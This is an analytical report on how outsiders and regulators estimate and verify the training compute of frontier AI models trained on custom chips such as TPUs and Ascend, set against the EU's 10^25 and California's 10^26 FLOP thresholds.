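| Claude | TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia, split not stated | Neither | No | Neither |

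Outsiders can use the size of a pod to estimate whether a model passed a threshold. Two pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips, running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 35 days, so Gemini 2.5 Pro is very likely above it. It is harder to tell whether the model passed California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because ten pods running at the same rate for 100 days would do 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and Google hasn't said how many pods it used.

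Google has since disclosed less. According to the news aggregator Particle News, it said that it trained Gemini 3 Pro entirely on TPUs. But the TPUs that Google could have used differ in 16-bit peak speed by a factor of five between v5p and Ironwood.

Anthropic uses chips from more than one supplier, which adds another unknown. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) claim in the SemiAnalysis article *TPUv7* that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 both rely mostly on TPUs and Trainium for training and for serving users. Even someone who knew Anthropic's total chip-hours would have to guess how it divided them between chips with different peak speeds.

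Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model, on its own Ascend accelerators and published its parameter count (135 billion) and number of training tokens (13.2 trillion). Outsiders can use these figures to estimate the training compute without knowing Ascend's peak speed. The short formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP.

Secrecy is also common among companies that use Nvidia chips. When Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the Commission's research centre, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training. Much of the study's advice is based on limited data and informal conversations with AI companies' employees.

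### Filling the gaps

If a developer doesn't name its chips, outsiders can guess them from the company and the year. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods section of its database documentation, gives the example of assuming that Google used the TPU generation of the time. For chips since v5p, a guess that is off by one generation changes the 16-bit peak by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Epoch AI also guesses the number format when a developer doesn't report it.

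The number of chips is harder to guess. Outsiders may rely on press reports, executives' remarks, or estimates of how many chips a supplier has shipped. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, enough to fill about 87 Ironwood pods the size of the one in the example run. But Google also sells and rents out TPUs, and it uses many of its own to serve customers, so the shipments give only a loose upper limit on the number of chips in any training run.

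Satellite images give a limit for a single site. Epoch AI tracks data centers from images and building permits, and estimates their power capacity. An outsider can then divide the power by the amount each chip needs. Epoch AI's formula for a 2025 training run is

power = 1.08 × 1.82 × power per chip × number of chips

The 1.08 factor covers cooling and other losses in the building, and the 1.82 factor covers the power drawn by the rest of the server. At those values, 100 megawatts could power about 73,000 Nvidia H100s, which draw 700 watts each. Epoch AI based the first factor on Google's disclosures about its data centers, so it should suit a TPU site well. The second comes from an Nvidia server, so a TPU server could need a different one.

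Large sites have so much capacity that this limit is little help in estimating a particular model's training compute. Epoch AI puts the New Carlisle data center, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s. If that equivalence holds for 16-bit arithmetic, the whole site would pass 10^26 FLOP in about four days at 40% utilisation. Outsiders can't tell from the site's size whether Anthropic used all of it for one model or a twentieth of it for each of several.

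Training time is often the weakest input. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found training time difficult to determine because so little information is public, and more often estimated chip-hours directly. Training must have ended by the model's release and can't have started before its chips became available, but the months between may also include testing, fine-tuning and idle chips.

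Outsiders can estimate training compute from cost when executives disclose roughly what a model cost, as some do. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI estimates that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Dividing a cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, but custom chips often have no market price. Cottier and colleagues looked up what buyers paid for GPUs but had to estimate what TPUs cost Google to make.

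An estimate based on cost also depends on what the quoted cost covers. Cottier and colleagues found that costs calculated from rental prices were about twice as high as those calculated from the hardware's loss in value plus its energy. An outsider who divides a company's internal cost by the rental price will therefore get about half the true compute. If the quoted cost includes experiments and failed attempts, the estimate will instead be too high, since these bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run.

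The example run shows how much each disclosure would help. Suppose the developer reveals only that it trained on Ironwood pods. An outsider might allow for one to four pods, 60 to 120 days of training, 30–50% utilisation (the range Epoch AI considers typical for large runs), and either BF16 or FP8 number formats.

| What the outsider knows | Estimated range (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Chip type | 3.3 × 10^25 to 8.8 × 10^26 |
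| Chip type and chip-hours | 5.0 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Chip type, chip-hours and number format | 5.0 × 10^25 to 8.3 × 10^25 |

The true figure is 6.6 × 10^25 operations. If the developer disclosed that it used about 20 million chip-hours and the BF16 format, the range of outside estimates would narrow from a factor of 27 to a factor of 1.7, which would put pre-training below California's threshold. The developer wouldn't have to reveal the model's size or the amount of training text.

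### Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra

Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, has the best-documented outside compute estimate of any Gemini model. Epoch AI estimated 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP by combining a hardware calculation with an estimate from benchmark scores.

The number of chips came from secondhand reports. SemiAnalysis suggested that Google could have used two groups of seven pods, with 4,096 TPU v4 chips per pod, or 57,344 chips in all. The technology publication The Information reported that Google had amassed 77,000 of the chips for the Gemini effort. Rahman wrote more cautiously in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* that Google used more chips than the 16,384 Meta used for Llama 3.1 but did not report precise details.

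Epoch AI assumed an MFU of 40–60%. In one version of its calculation, it gave the training time as three to six months in the explanation but used one to six months in the code.

| Input | Low | High | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 chips | 57,344 | 77,000 | 66,400 |
| Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | 275 | 275 | 275 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 60% | 49% |
| Time (30-day months) | 1 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Total (FLOP) | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 5.7 × 10^25 |

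The middle column uses the geometric mean of each range, and its total is close to the hardware estimate of 6 × 10^25 that Epoch AI reported before combining it with the benchmark evidence. If the code had used three to six months, as the explanation did, the middle estimate would have been about 10^26, right at the threshold in Biden's executive order instead of comfortably below it.

Training time accounts for more than half of the about twelvefold range, measured on a logarithmic scale. Utilisation contributes a factor of 1.5, though its true range is probably wider. PaLM, which was trained on the same type of chip, achieved 31% utilisation over all its chip-hours. Using 31% instead of 49% would lower the middle estimate to 3.6 × 10^25.

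Epoch AI labels its final figure for Gemini Ultra "low-precision". Its documentation uses different labels, which stand for 90% ranges of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. Epoch puts its GPT-4 estimate, which also relies on secondhand reports, in the widest class. Even a factor of ten would give Gemini Ultra a range of 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes both the EU and California thresholds. The lower end seems too low, because the lowest hardware inputs give 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The public evidence is good enough to put Gemini Ultra above the EU threshold, but not to say with confidence whether it is above or below California's threshold of 10^26.

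Estimates have also changed without new disclosures from Google. Epoch AI's figure appears to have been about 9 × 10^25 in early 2024, and SemiAnalysis plotted the model at about 7 × 10^25 that June.

### Working back from benchmark scores

Epoch AI can sometimes estimate a model's compute from its performance, even if the developer has disclosed nothing about training. The method relies on the tendency of models trained with more compute to score higher on standard tests:

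1. Collect test scores for models whose compute is known.
2. For each test, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute. The curve flattens at both ends because scores can't go below zero or above 100%.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the unknown model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median across the tests.

Epoch AI checked the method by treating models with known compute as unknown and estimating them from the others.

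| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 fell on the wrong side of the EU threshold. The method infers more compute from better performance, so its error can be large for a model like DeepSeek-V2, whose developer got unusually good performance from little compute.

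Epoch AI used this method for Gemini 1.5 Pro and got 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An error of a factor of 2.2 in either direction would give a range of 7.3 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the benchmark estimate alone isn't enough to determine whether the model is above the EU threshold.

The method has worked less well as training has changed. Developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the training compute of newer ones. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute for this reason. It also declined to estimate Gemini 2.5 Pro's and that of other reasoning models, which raise their scores by using more compute when they answer.

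For both Gemini models, Epoch AI says only that training likely took more than 10^25 FLOP, because the models perform at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro or probably build on a model that does, and because Google has plenty of chips. Gemini 1.5 Pro's own figure comes from benchmarks, which weakens the comparison, but the chips are strong evidence. In December 2024, Google said it had connected more than 100,000 Trillium chips in one network and had used Trillium to train Gemini 2.0. If 100,000 Trillium chips ran for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would do 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Google didn't say how many it used for the model, so anything from just above 10^25 to well above 10^26 FLOP would fit what it disclosed.

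### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI has listed 33 publicly announced models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The list is old, since Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* dates the count of "over 30" to June 2025. It also reports that companies announced about two such models a month in 2024. At that rate, the number would have roughly doubled by late 2026.

The list doesn't include the hardware, but the developers' names give a fair idea of which models ran on custom chips.

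| Developer and likely chips | Models on the list | Models with a compute figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google, on TPUs | 6 | 2 |
| Huawei, on Ascend | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic, on a mixture | 5 | 5 |
| All others | 21 | 17 |

Seven of the 33 models probably ran on their developers' own chips, and Epoch AI gives a compute figure for only three of those: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Pangu Ultra. Of those three figures, Epoch AI labels only Pangu Ultra's high-precision. All five figures for Anthropic's models are low-precision or speculative.

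Epoch AI gives no figure for eight models: Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and video generators Veo 2 and Veo 3, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Sora. It believes another 22 models are below 10^25 but can't confidently rule out that they exceed it. None of Amazon's Nova models is among the 33, but Epoch AI checked Amazon only briefly. It searched more thoroughly at seven companies that it knew had enough hardware, including Google, Meta and OpenAI.

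Epoch AI's figures also don't measure what the laws count, because its database records fine-tuning separately from the main training total. If the example run continued with the reinforcement learning described earlier and Epoch AI classed that phase as fine-tuning, the main entry would be 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but the total for California's threshold would be 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

Fewer estimates are above 10^26. The first model Epoch AI estimated to be above that level was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The list of 33 gives Grok-3 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, with a probable range for Opus 4 of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. A summary on Epoch AI's website lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. xAI trains on Nvidia chips, so Opus 4 is the only one of these three models that may have used custom accelerators, and it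 may not be above the threshold.

"Known" is an important qualification, because developers may have trained larger models since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. The same summary estimates that training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year. If the largest runs kept to that rate, the largest in mid-2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI has projected around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but that is an extrapolation and doesn't identify any of them.

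Epoch AI had already put Grok-3 above the 10^26 threshold when Brookings published *What is California's AI safety law?*, after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The Brookings explainer says that no current model meets the threshold and that it is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. Epoch AI rates its Grok-3 estimate as high-precision, and even if the estimate were three times too high, the model would still be at 1.5 × 10^26.

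Meta's disclosures for Llama 3.1 405B disprove the second part of the claim without any outside estimate of chips or time. That 2024 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is within a factor of three of 10^26. Brookings also says that about five to eight companies fall under the law. This seems inconsistent with its account of the threshold, because the law covers only companies that have trained a model above the threshold or started to.

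Writers can also introduce mistakes when they copy estimates. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives Gemini 1.5 a total of 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP and credits an Epoch AI dataset. That is three times Epoch AI's later figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro and the same as its figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so Gupta and colleagues may have used the older model's number for the newer one.

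### How past estimates turned out

Few outside estimates can be checked against a later disclosure. One exception is Llama 3.1 405B, which SemiAnalysis plotted at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in June 2024, a month before Meta released it. Meta's details give 3.8 × 10^25 by the short formula, so the estimate was about 30% too high, or 23% against the more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25. That is a good result, but Meta was unusually open about its plans and used chips with public datasheets.

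Google has never published a training total for a Gemini model, so outsiders cannot check their Gemini estimates in the same way. They can instead apply the usual assumptions to PaLM and compare the result with Google's own total. PaLM's 8.4 million chip-hours and Epoch AI's typical utilisation of 30–50% give 2.5 × 10^24 to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Google reported 2.56 × 10^24, just above the bottom of that range. Reflection AI's Beam achieved 13% utilisation over its pre-training hours, so its true total would be far below a range estimated this way.

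A default utilisation can also be too low. For the large model in *Thomson*, a flat 30% would have given less than half of the developer's reported total, which used utilisation measured at each stage. But the measured figure for one stage was 85%, far above any published MFU for a large language model, so the developer may have measured something closer to the share of time its chips were busy. If so, the flat 30% could be the better estimate.

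These cases suggest that an outsider who knows the chip-hours and assumes a default utilisation can usually estimate training compute to within a factor of two or three, though assuming 50% utilisation for Beam would give nearly four times the true figure. The errors are likely to be larger for Gemini, because Google withholds the chip-hours too.

Estimates of a whole company's compute are uncertain in much the same way. Epoch AI publishes ranges for five leading developers, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but one of its researchers says they have no "great estimate" for each company.

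### Why developers keep the numbers private

OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute in 2023. Rivals could learn much of how a model was made from its parameter and token counts, and how well a company's chips and software work from its utilisation. A low utilisation figure could also put off customers of a company like Google, which sells access to its accelerators.

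The security case for secrecy is strongest for details such as where a company trains its models and how it connects its data centers, which could help someone trying to steal a model or disrupt its training. The case is much weaker for total training compute, because knowing that a model took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP wouldn't help a thief find its weights.

A total also reveals less about how the model was trained. The example run's 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP could come from training a model with 275 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, or one with 110 billion on 100 trillion. Competitors could still compare the total with the model's test scores to see how efficiently the developer trains. Some companies have published their totals anyway. The startup Inflection, for example, gave a figure of 10^25 FLOP when it announced its Inflection-2 model.

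Inflection was less precise about its next model, saying only that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's total, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. But Epoch AI recorded 10^25 for Inflection-2.5, reasoning that it performed better than Inflection-2 and must have used at least as much compute.

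Gupta and colleagues call public disclosure of training compute beneficial, even though they think thresholds based on it are misguided. Disclosure would let people outside government see which models the thresholds cover and whether they are set sensibly. It would also improve estimates for models whose compute is undisclosed, because the benchmark method needs models with known compute. The largest such model in Epoch AI's test is Llama 3 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so any estimate above 10^26 FLOP has to extend the method's curves beyond the models used to check them.

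## How regulators can check a developer's figure

Unlike outsiders, the European Commission can order a developer to explain its compute figure and fine it for a false answer. Checking that answer against someone else's records is harder, especially when the developer designed the chips, runs the data center and wrote the profiling software.

### What reaches the regulator

A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP has to send the European Commission its estimate and method within two weeks. Erben and colleagues note that the AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models below the threshold to keep technical documentation that covers training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption, though some open-source models are exempt. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office gets this documentation on request, so a developer that calculates 9 × 10^24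 FLOP has to share the figure only if the office asks for it.

The European Commission's guidelines also call for providers to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty of the result. They don't mention the raw measurements, so a developer could record that its chips averaged 40% utilisation and later delete the logs that showed it.

Erben and colleagues recommend a fuller file that gives the number and type of chips for each phase of training, the number format, the expected utilisation based on small test runs, the assumed rate of hardware failures, and the shortest and longest planned durations. They cite two sections of Meta's Llama 3 paper as a good example, although Meta left out the training timeline and some details of its data. For a custom chip, the file would also need the inputs used to calculate peak speed.

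In California, developers don't have to file a compute figure. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so that office is the most likely to ask for a figure, probably as part of an investigation. It would need a reason to suspect that a company had wrongly treated itself as exempt, but the safety reports that the state receives come from companies that already accept that the law covers them. If the developer in the example run concludes that training its model took 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, it files nothing as a frontier developer.

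### The Commission's powers and their first use

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures (including a model's withdrawal from the market) and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €400 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €12 billion.

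The Commission can request a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider meets its duties. The documentation includes training compute, so the AI Office can ask for the chip count, hours, peak speed and utilisation behind a total. An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*), as can a refusal to answer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

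If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, describes the access the Commission can demand, which may include the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

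Access to the weights would help with the architecture-based method. An official could count the parameters directly and, with the source code, work out how many are active for each token. In the example run, that would confirm the 275 billion active parameters but not the 40 trillion tokens, because a finished model doesn't contain a count of the text it processed. The official needs training records to check the token count. The regulation mentions hosting infrastructure but not training clusters, though its reference to employees' access may be broad enough to cover both.

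The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work. It must consider whether they had contracts with the provider or its competitors during at least the previous 12 months. This could make it harder to appoint experts on custom chips, since many people who know a company's accelerators well have worked for the company or bought its services.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A chatbot that Google builds on its own Gemini model is an example. For these systems, Mondaq reports, the AI Office can inspect the provider's premises and interview people.

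Those inspection powers concern the AI system, while the compute threshold concerns the model. Officials investigating a chatbot could enter the offices of a company that also trained the model, but it is unclear whether they could use the visit to collect training records, and nobody appears to have tested this.

The AI Office sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

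TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* summarises a later interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. She named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) adds that the requests to several Chinese companies were binding. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, says the title was "Simple request for information". That sounds voluntary, but ignoring such a request about a general-purpose model can lead to a fine.

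None of these accounts mentions training compute. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The request for summaries of training data is the most relevant, since a complete summary might help an official judge whether a token count is plausible. The AI Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties, so it must have had some view of which providers were in that class.

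The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it doesn't appear to have done so yet. Until it does, outsiders can't check whether a model is missing from the list. Staffing may be one constraint. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's staff work on AI safety, and they have many duties besides checking compute. The Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

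### Comparing two counts

The easiest check is to ask for both the hardware-based and the architecture-based estimate. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a more than tenfold gap between them as evidence that the provider has broken the rules.

Allowing a tenfold gap between estimates is far too generous near a threshold. A provider could submit estimates of 6 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which differ by less than a factor of ten but fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold. A gap of a factor of two or three is enough to justify asking for the inputs, though it doesn't show whether the provider was honest.

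The check also fails if the developer lowers both estimates by the same factor. Suppose the developer in the example run reports 20 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion. The architecture-based total falls by half to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer also reports 20% utilisation instead of 40%, the hardware-based total falls to the same figure.

The official still has to judge whether 20% utilisation is believable. For a widely used GPU, other developers' results give some idea. For a new custom accelerator, the developer may have the only results from large training runs. In any case, 20% is within the usual range for language models.

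Officials can catch a bigger lie by checking the claimed utilisation. To bring the example run just below 10^25 FLOP, the developer would have to claim utilisation of about 6%, less than half of the 13% that Reflection AI's Beam averaged over all its pre-training hours. An official should ask why a company spent so much on a run that used so little of its chips' capacity.

Regulators can also estimate compute from a model's benchmark scores, as Epoch AI does. This method needs no data from the developer and works equally well for any chip. Erben and colleagues suggest using it for spot checks on models that are supposedly well below the threshold. The estimates are typically off by a factor of about two, so they can catch a model that a developer has left out or whose compute it has drastically undercounted, but not one that is 20% over the threshold.

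### Inspecting logs

When a developer rents chips, regulators can use the cloud company's billing records to detect a false chip count or running time. The cloud company's data on traffic between chips can also help show what kind of work the chips were doing. Tens of thousands of accelerators running on one fast network for two months are probably training a large model.

Even these records give only an upper limit, because the cloud company may not know how much of the rented time went to the model. Since about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, the Commission might also need help from other governments to get the data. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which the developer asks its cloud company for the records and submits them as proof.

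With an in-house fleet, asking the cloud company means asking the developer again. The official can still inspect internal logs, and several kinds may exist:

| Record | What it shows | How an official could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling software | Which chips each job had, and for how long | Compare with electricity use |
| Saved checkpoints | The model's state at particular times | Rerun a few steps from one and compare the result with the next |
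| Training log | Tokens processed and prediction error at each step | See whether saved versions of the model give the same errors |
| Profiler output | Operations per step and the time each step took | Recalculate the operations from the model's size |

The last test matters most for custom software. Even if the developer wrote the profiler, an official doesn't have to trust its count of operations, because anyone can recalculate it as six operations per active parameter per token, plus attention. The time each step took is harder to verify without running the same program on the same type of chip.

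Rerunning part of the training would be the strongest test, but it could need thousands of chips, and the developer would have to supply them if nobody rents out that type of chip. The results might also differ slightly even if the developer was honest, because repeating a large computation doesn't always give identical results. A few reruns would show that the rerun steps happened, but not that the developer had disclosed every step.

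A developer could easily falsify one log, but falsifying all of them so that they still agree would be much harder, especially if an official can choose which days to examine. The Commission would therefore learn more from a sample of raw records than from a longer explanation of the total. Google already tracks which of its TPUs are assigned to each job to see how well it uses its fleet, so a company like Google shouldn't need new measurements to produce such a sample.

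Erben and colleagues describe a more ambitious proposal in which each chip records its own activity, regulators regularly inspect the records, and someone tracks the chips from the factory onward. They say the technology isn't available yet and would need cooperation from governments, chip makers and cloud companies around the world. With custom accelerators, the company under inspection would also design the device that records its work, so an outside party would have to examine the chip's design as well as its logs.

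### Whistleblowers and large clusters

Employees are the only source of inside information that doesn't depend on management's cooperation. EU whistleblower rules apply to breaches of the AI Act, and The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has launched an online tool for reporting them. When a developer rents chips, people at both the developer and the chip provider could notice an undercount, whereas with an in-house fleet all the potential witnesses work for the developer or its contractors.

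Whistleblowers may know only some of the relevant facts. An engineer who works on the training program may know the token count but not what the compliance staff reported, while a data center manager may know how many chips ran but not which model they were training. A whistleblower may help most by telling officials which log to request.

Regulators can also look for the clusters themselves, which helps them find models that a developer never declared. Erben and colleagues list public announcements, reporting rules like the one in Executive Order 14110, sales records from chip vendors, satellite images and energy tracking. They see monitoring without the owner's cooperation as a last resort because it is intrusive.

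Sales records are much less useful when a developer designs its own chips, because those chips don't appear in a vendor's list of large GPU sales. Regulators can still see the buildings and power lines, but these don't show which model the developer trained there.

### How much an in-house fleet could have done

Officials can calculate the most operations a fleet could have performed without knowing its utilisation. In the example run, 9,216 Ironwood chips ran for 90 days. At the peak speed of 2,307 TFLOP/s for BF16:

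9,216 × 7,776,000 × 2.307 × 10^15 ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP

If the chips might have used FP8, the limit doubles to 3.3 × 10^26. Both limits are above California's threshold, so the calculation can't show that the model stayed below it. The same method could show this for a shorter run. A single pod needs at least 54 days to reach 10^26 operations in BF16, or 27 days in FP8, so if officials could confirm that the developer used one pod for only three weeks, they could conclude without any other information that the run stayed below the threshold.

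**Power use.** Electricity records could replace the developer's chip count and dates in the calculation above, because the power company, rather than the developer, usually reads the meter. In its launch post for Ironwood, Google put a full pod's power use at nearly 10 megawatts, or about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours over 90 days. If an official saw that much electricity go to a site with only Ironwood chips, they could infer roughly 90 days of work by one pod, which gives about the same limit of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in BF16.

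The electricity figure is less strict than the chip count. Ironwood can lower its clock rate to save energy, which may let it do more operations per kilowatt-hour. It is also unclear how much of the site's cooling Google included. The biggest difficulty is that a meter normally covers a whole site. If ten pods share the site, the limit rises tenfold unless the developer's own records show what each pod did.

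Energy figures from the developer are weaker evidence. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a compute estimate with the energy consumption that the provider documents. But the documented figure may itself be an estimate, which a developer could calculate by multiplying chip-hours by the power each chip draws. If the chip-hours were wrong, the energy figure would be wrong by the same factor, so the comparison would not reveal the error.

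**Chip purchases.** Companies that design accelerators usually pay a foundry, such as TSMC, to manufacture them. The foundry and any design partner know roughly how many chips they delivered, which gives an upper limit on the size of the fleet. That limit is loose. Epoch AI estimates that about 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026. If all of them were Ironwood chips running at their BF16 peak for 90 days, they would do 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, about 140 times California's threshold. Delivery records would be more useful for a new type of chip, because they might show that the company didn't have enough chips for the run it describes.

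If the developer also rents out chips of the same type, an official could confirm their peak speed with a timing test. Training a small model on them would show what utilisation they can achieve, though small jobs usually run more efficiently than large ones. Neither test would show how many chips trained a Gemini model or for how long.

Illinois' SB 315 uses the same 10^26 threshold as California and provides for independent auditors. An auditor with access to scheduling logs, checkpoints and electricity bills could establish the total more precisely than outside evidence allows. An audit that only examined whether a company followed its safety policies wouldn't check the compute figure. A developer that believes it is below the threshold also has no reason to hire an auditor who might find that it is above it.

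### Would a developer understate its total?

Developers of the largest models have little reason to lie about compute. Their models are so far above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP that a small understatement would not bring them below it. The developer in the example run would have to hide about 85% of its pre-training, and the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have to hide 98%. A lie that large would be hard to reconcile with the model's performance and the company's spending. The developer would also gain little, because the Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold. A false answer to an information request, meanwhile, could cost the company 3% of its turnover.

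That argument is convincing for the largest models but much weaker near a threshold. If a developer used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, lowering its figure by 17% would bring it below 10^25, and a 17% difference is within the error that the Commission tolerates. The developer might be able to do this without writing anything false, by choosing the lower of two reasonable methods, leaving out work that the guidelines make optional, or forecasting a slightly lower utilisation. Of the checks above, perhaps only a full inspection of the logs is precise enough to show that the true total was higher.

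The threat of a fine is also smaller for the companies most likely to be near the EU threshold. For a provider with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million. A company that can afford its own accelerators will usually be much larger and face a higher maximum fine, but it may also train mid-sized models that could fall close to 10^25.

California's threshold is ten times higher, so some of the richest developers could have models near it. The deterrent is weaker still there, because a developer that decides it is below 10^26 makes no statement to the state that could later prove false. In the example, the total after reinforcement learning was 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and counting the text that the model read during its attempts took it over the threshold. An attorney general challenging the lower figure would need token counts for each phase of training, and the developer would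 probably have the only copy.

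## How far errors move a model across a threshold, and proposed remedies

After reinforcement learning, the example run totals 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, about ten times the EU threshold and 1% below California's. Almost any overcount would put it above California's threshold, but it would take several undercounts at once to put it below the EU's.

### Adding up the errors

The table shows how each mistake, made alone, changes the example run's total. In all but the last two rows, the developer correctly counts reinforcement learning compute from its token logs.

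| Mistake | Pre-training (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 × 10^25 | 9.9 × 10^25 | No |
| Uses one die's peak speed for the whole chip | 3.3 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Multiplies the FP8 peak by utilisation measured against BF16 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Applies the MFU while running (45%) to all 90 days | 7.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Applies hardware utilisation (56%) to all 90 days | 9.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes |
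| Uses the share of time the chips were busy (89%) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Leaves out generating the attempts | 6.6 × 10^25 | 8.25 × 10^25 | No |
| Leaves out all reinforcement learning | 6.6 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 | No |

Errors in the hardware-based formula multiply. A developer that combined the FP8 peak with the share of busy time would overstate pre-training by a factor of 4.4 and get 2.9 × 10^26. Omissions instead subtract a fixed amount. An error in one phase changes the total proportionally less than it changes that phase, so doubling the pre-training figure raises the total by only two thirds.

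Other mistakes can cancel out. A developer that counts 18,432 devices instead of 9,216 chips still gets the right total if it also uses the peak speed of one device. Using the FP8 peak also gives the right total if utilisation is measured against that peak.

Errors can also cancel out. Using one die's peak speed halves the pre-training figure, and using the share of busy time multiplies it by 2.2. Together they make the figure only 11% too high, which would seem consistent with the architecture-based count. If the developer then corrected only one of the mistakes, its figure for the next run would be wrong by a factor of about two.

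The example run's pre-training figure is well above the EU threshold of 10^25 and would have to be halved three times to fall below it.

Small errors can also add up. Suppose a developer knows its chip-hours to within 3% and its utilisation to within 15%, and uncertainty about what to include could shift the total by another 10%. If the three errors are independent, they typically combine to about 18%. If they all point the same way, the total could be 30% too high or 26% too low. A developer that settled every doubtful point in its own favour would end up near the lower figure.

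### The 30% margin

The European Commission's guidelines accept an estimate if the provider judges it accurate "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". If R is the reported figure and T the true one, this means

0.7 × R ≤ T ≤ 1.3 × R

Because the margin is a share of the reported figure, it allows less undercounting than overcounting. A provider can report up to 43% more than the true total but only 23% less. The developer whose three small errors made its total 26% too low would be outside the margin.

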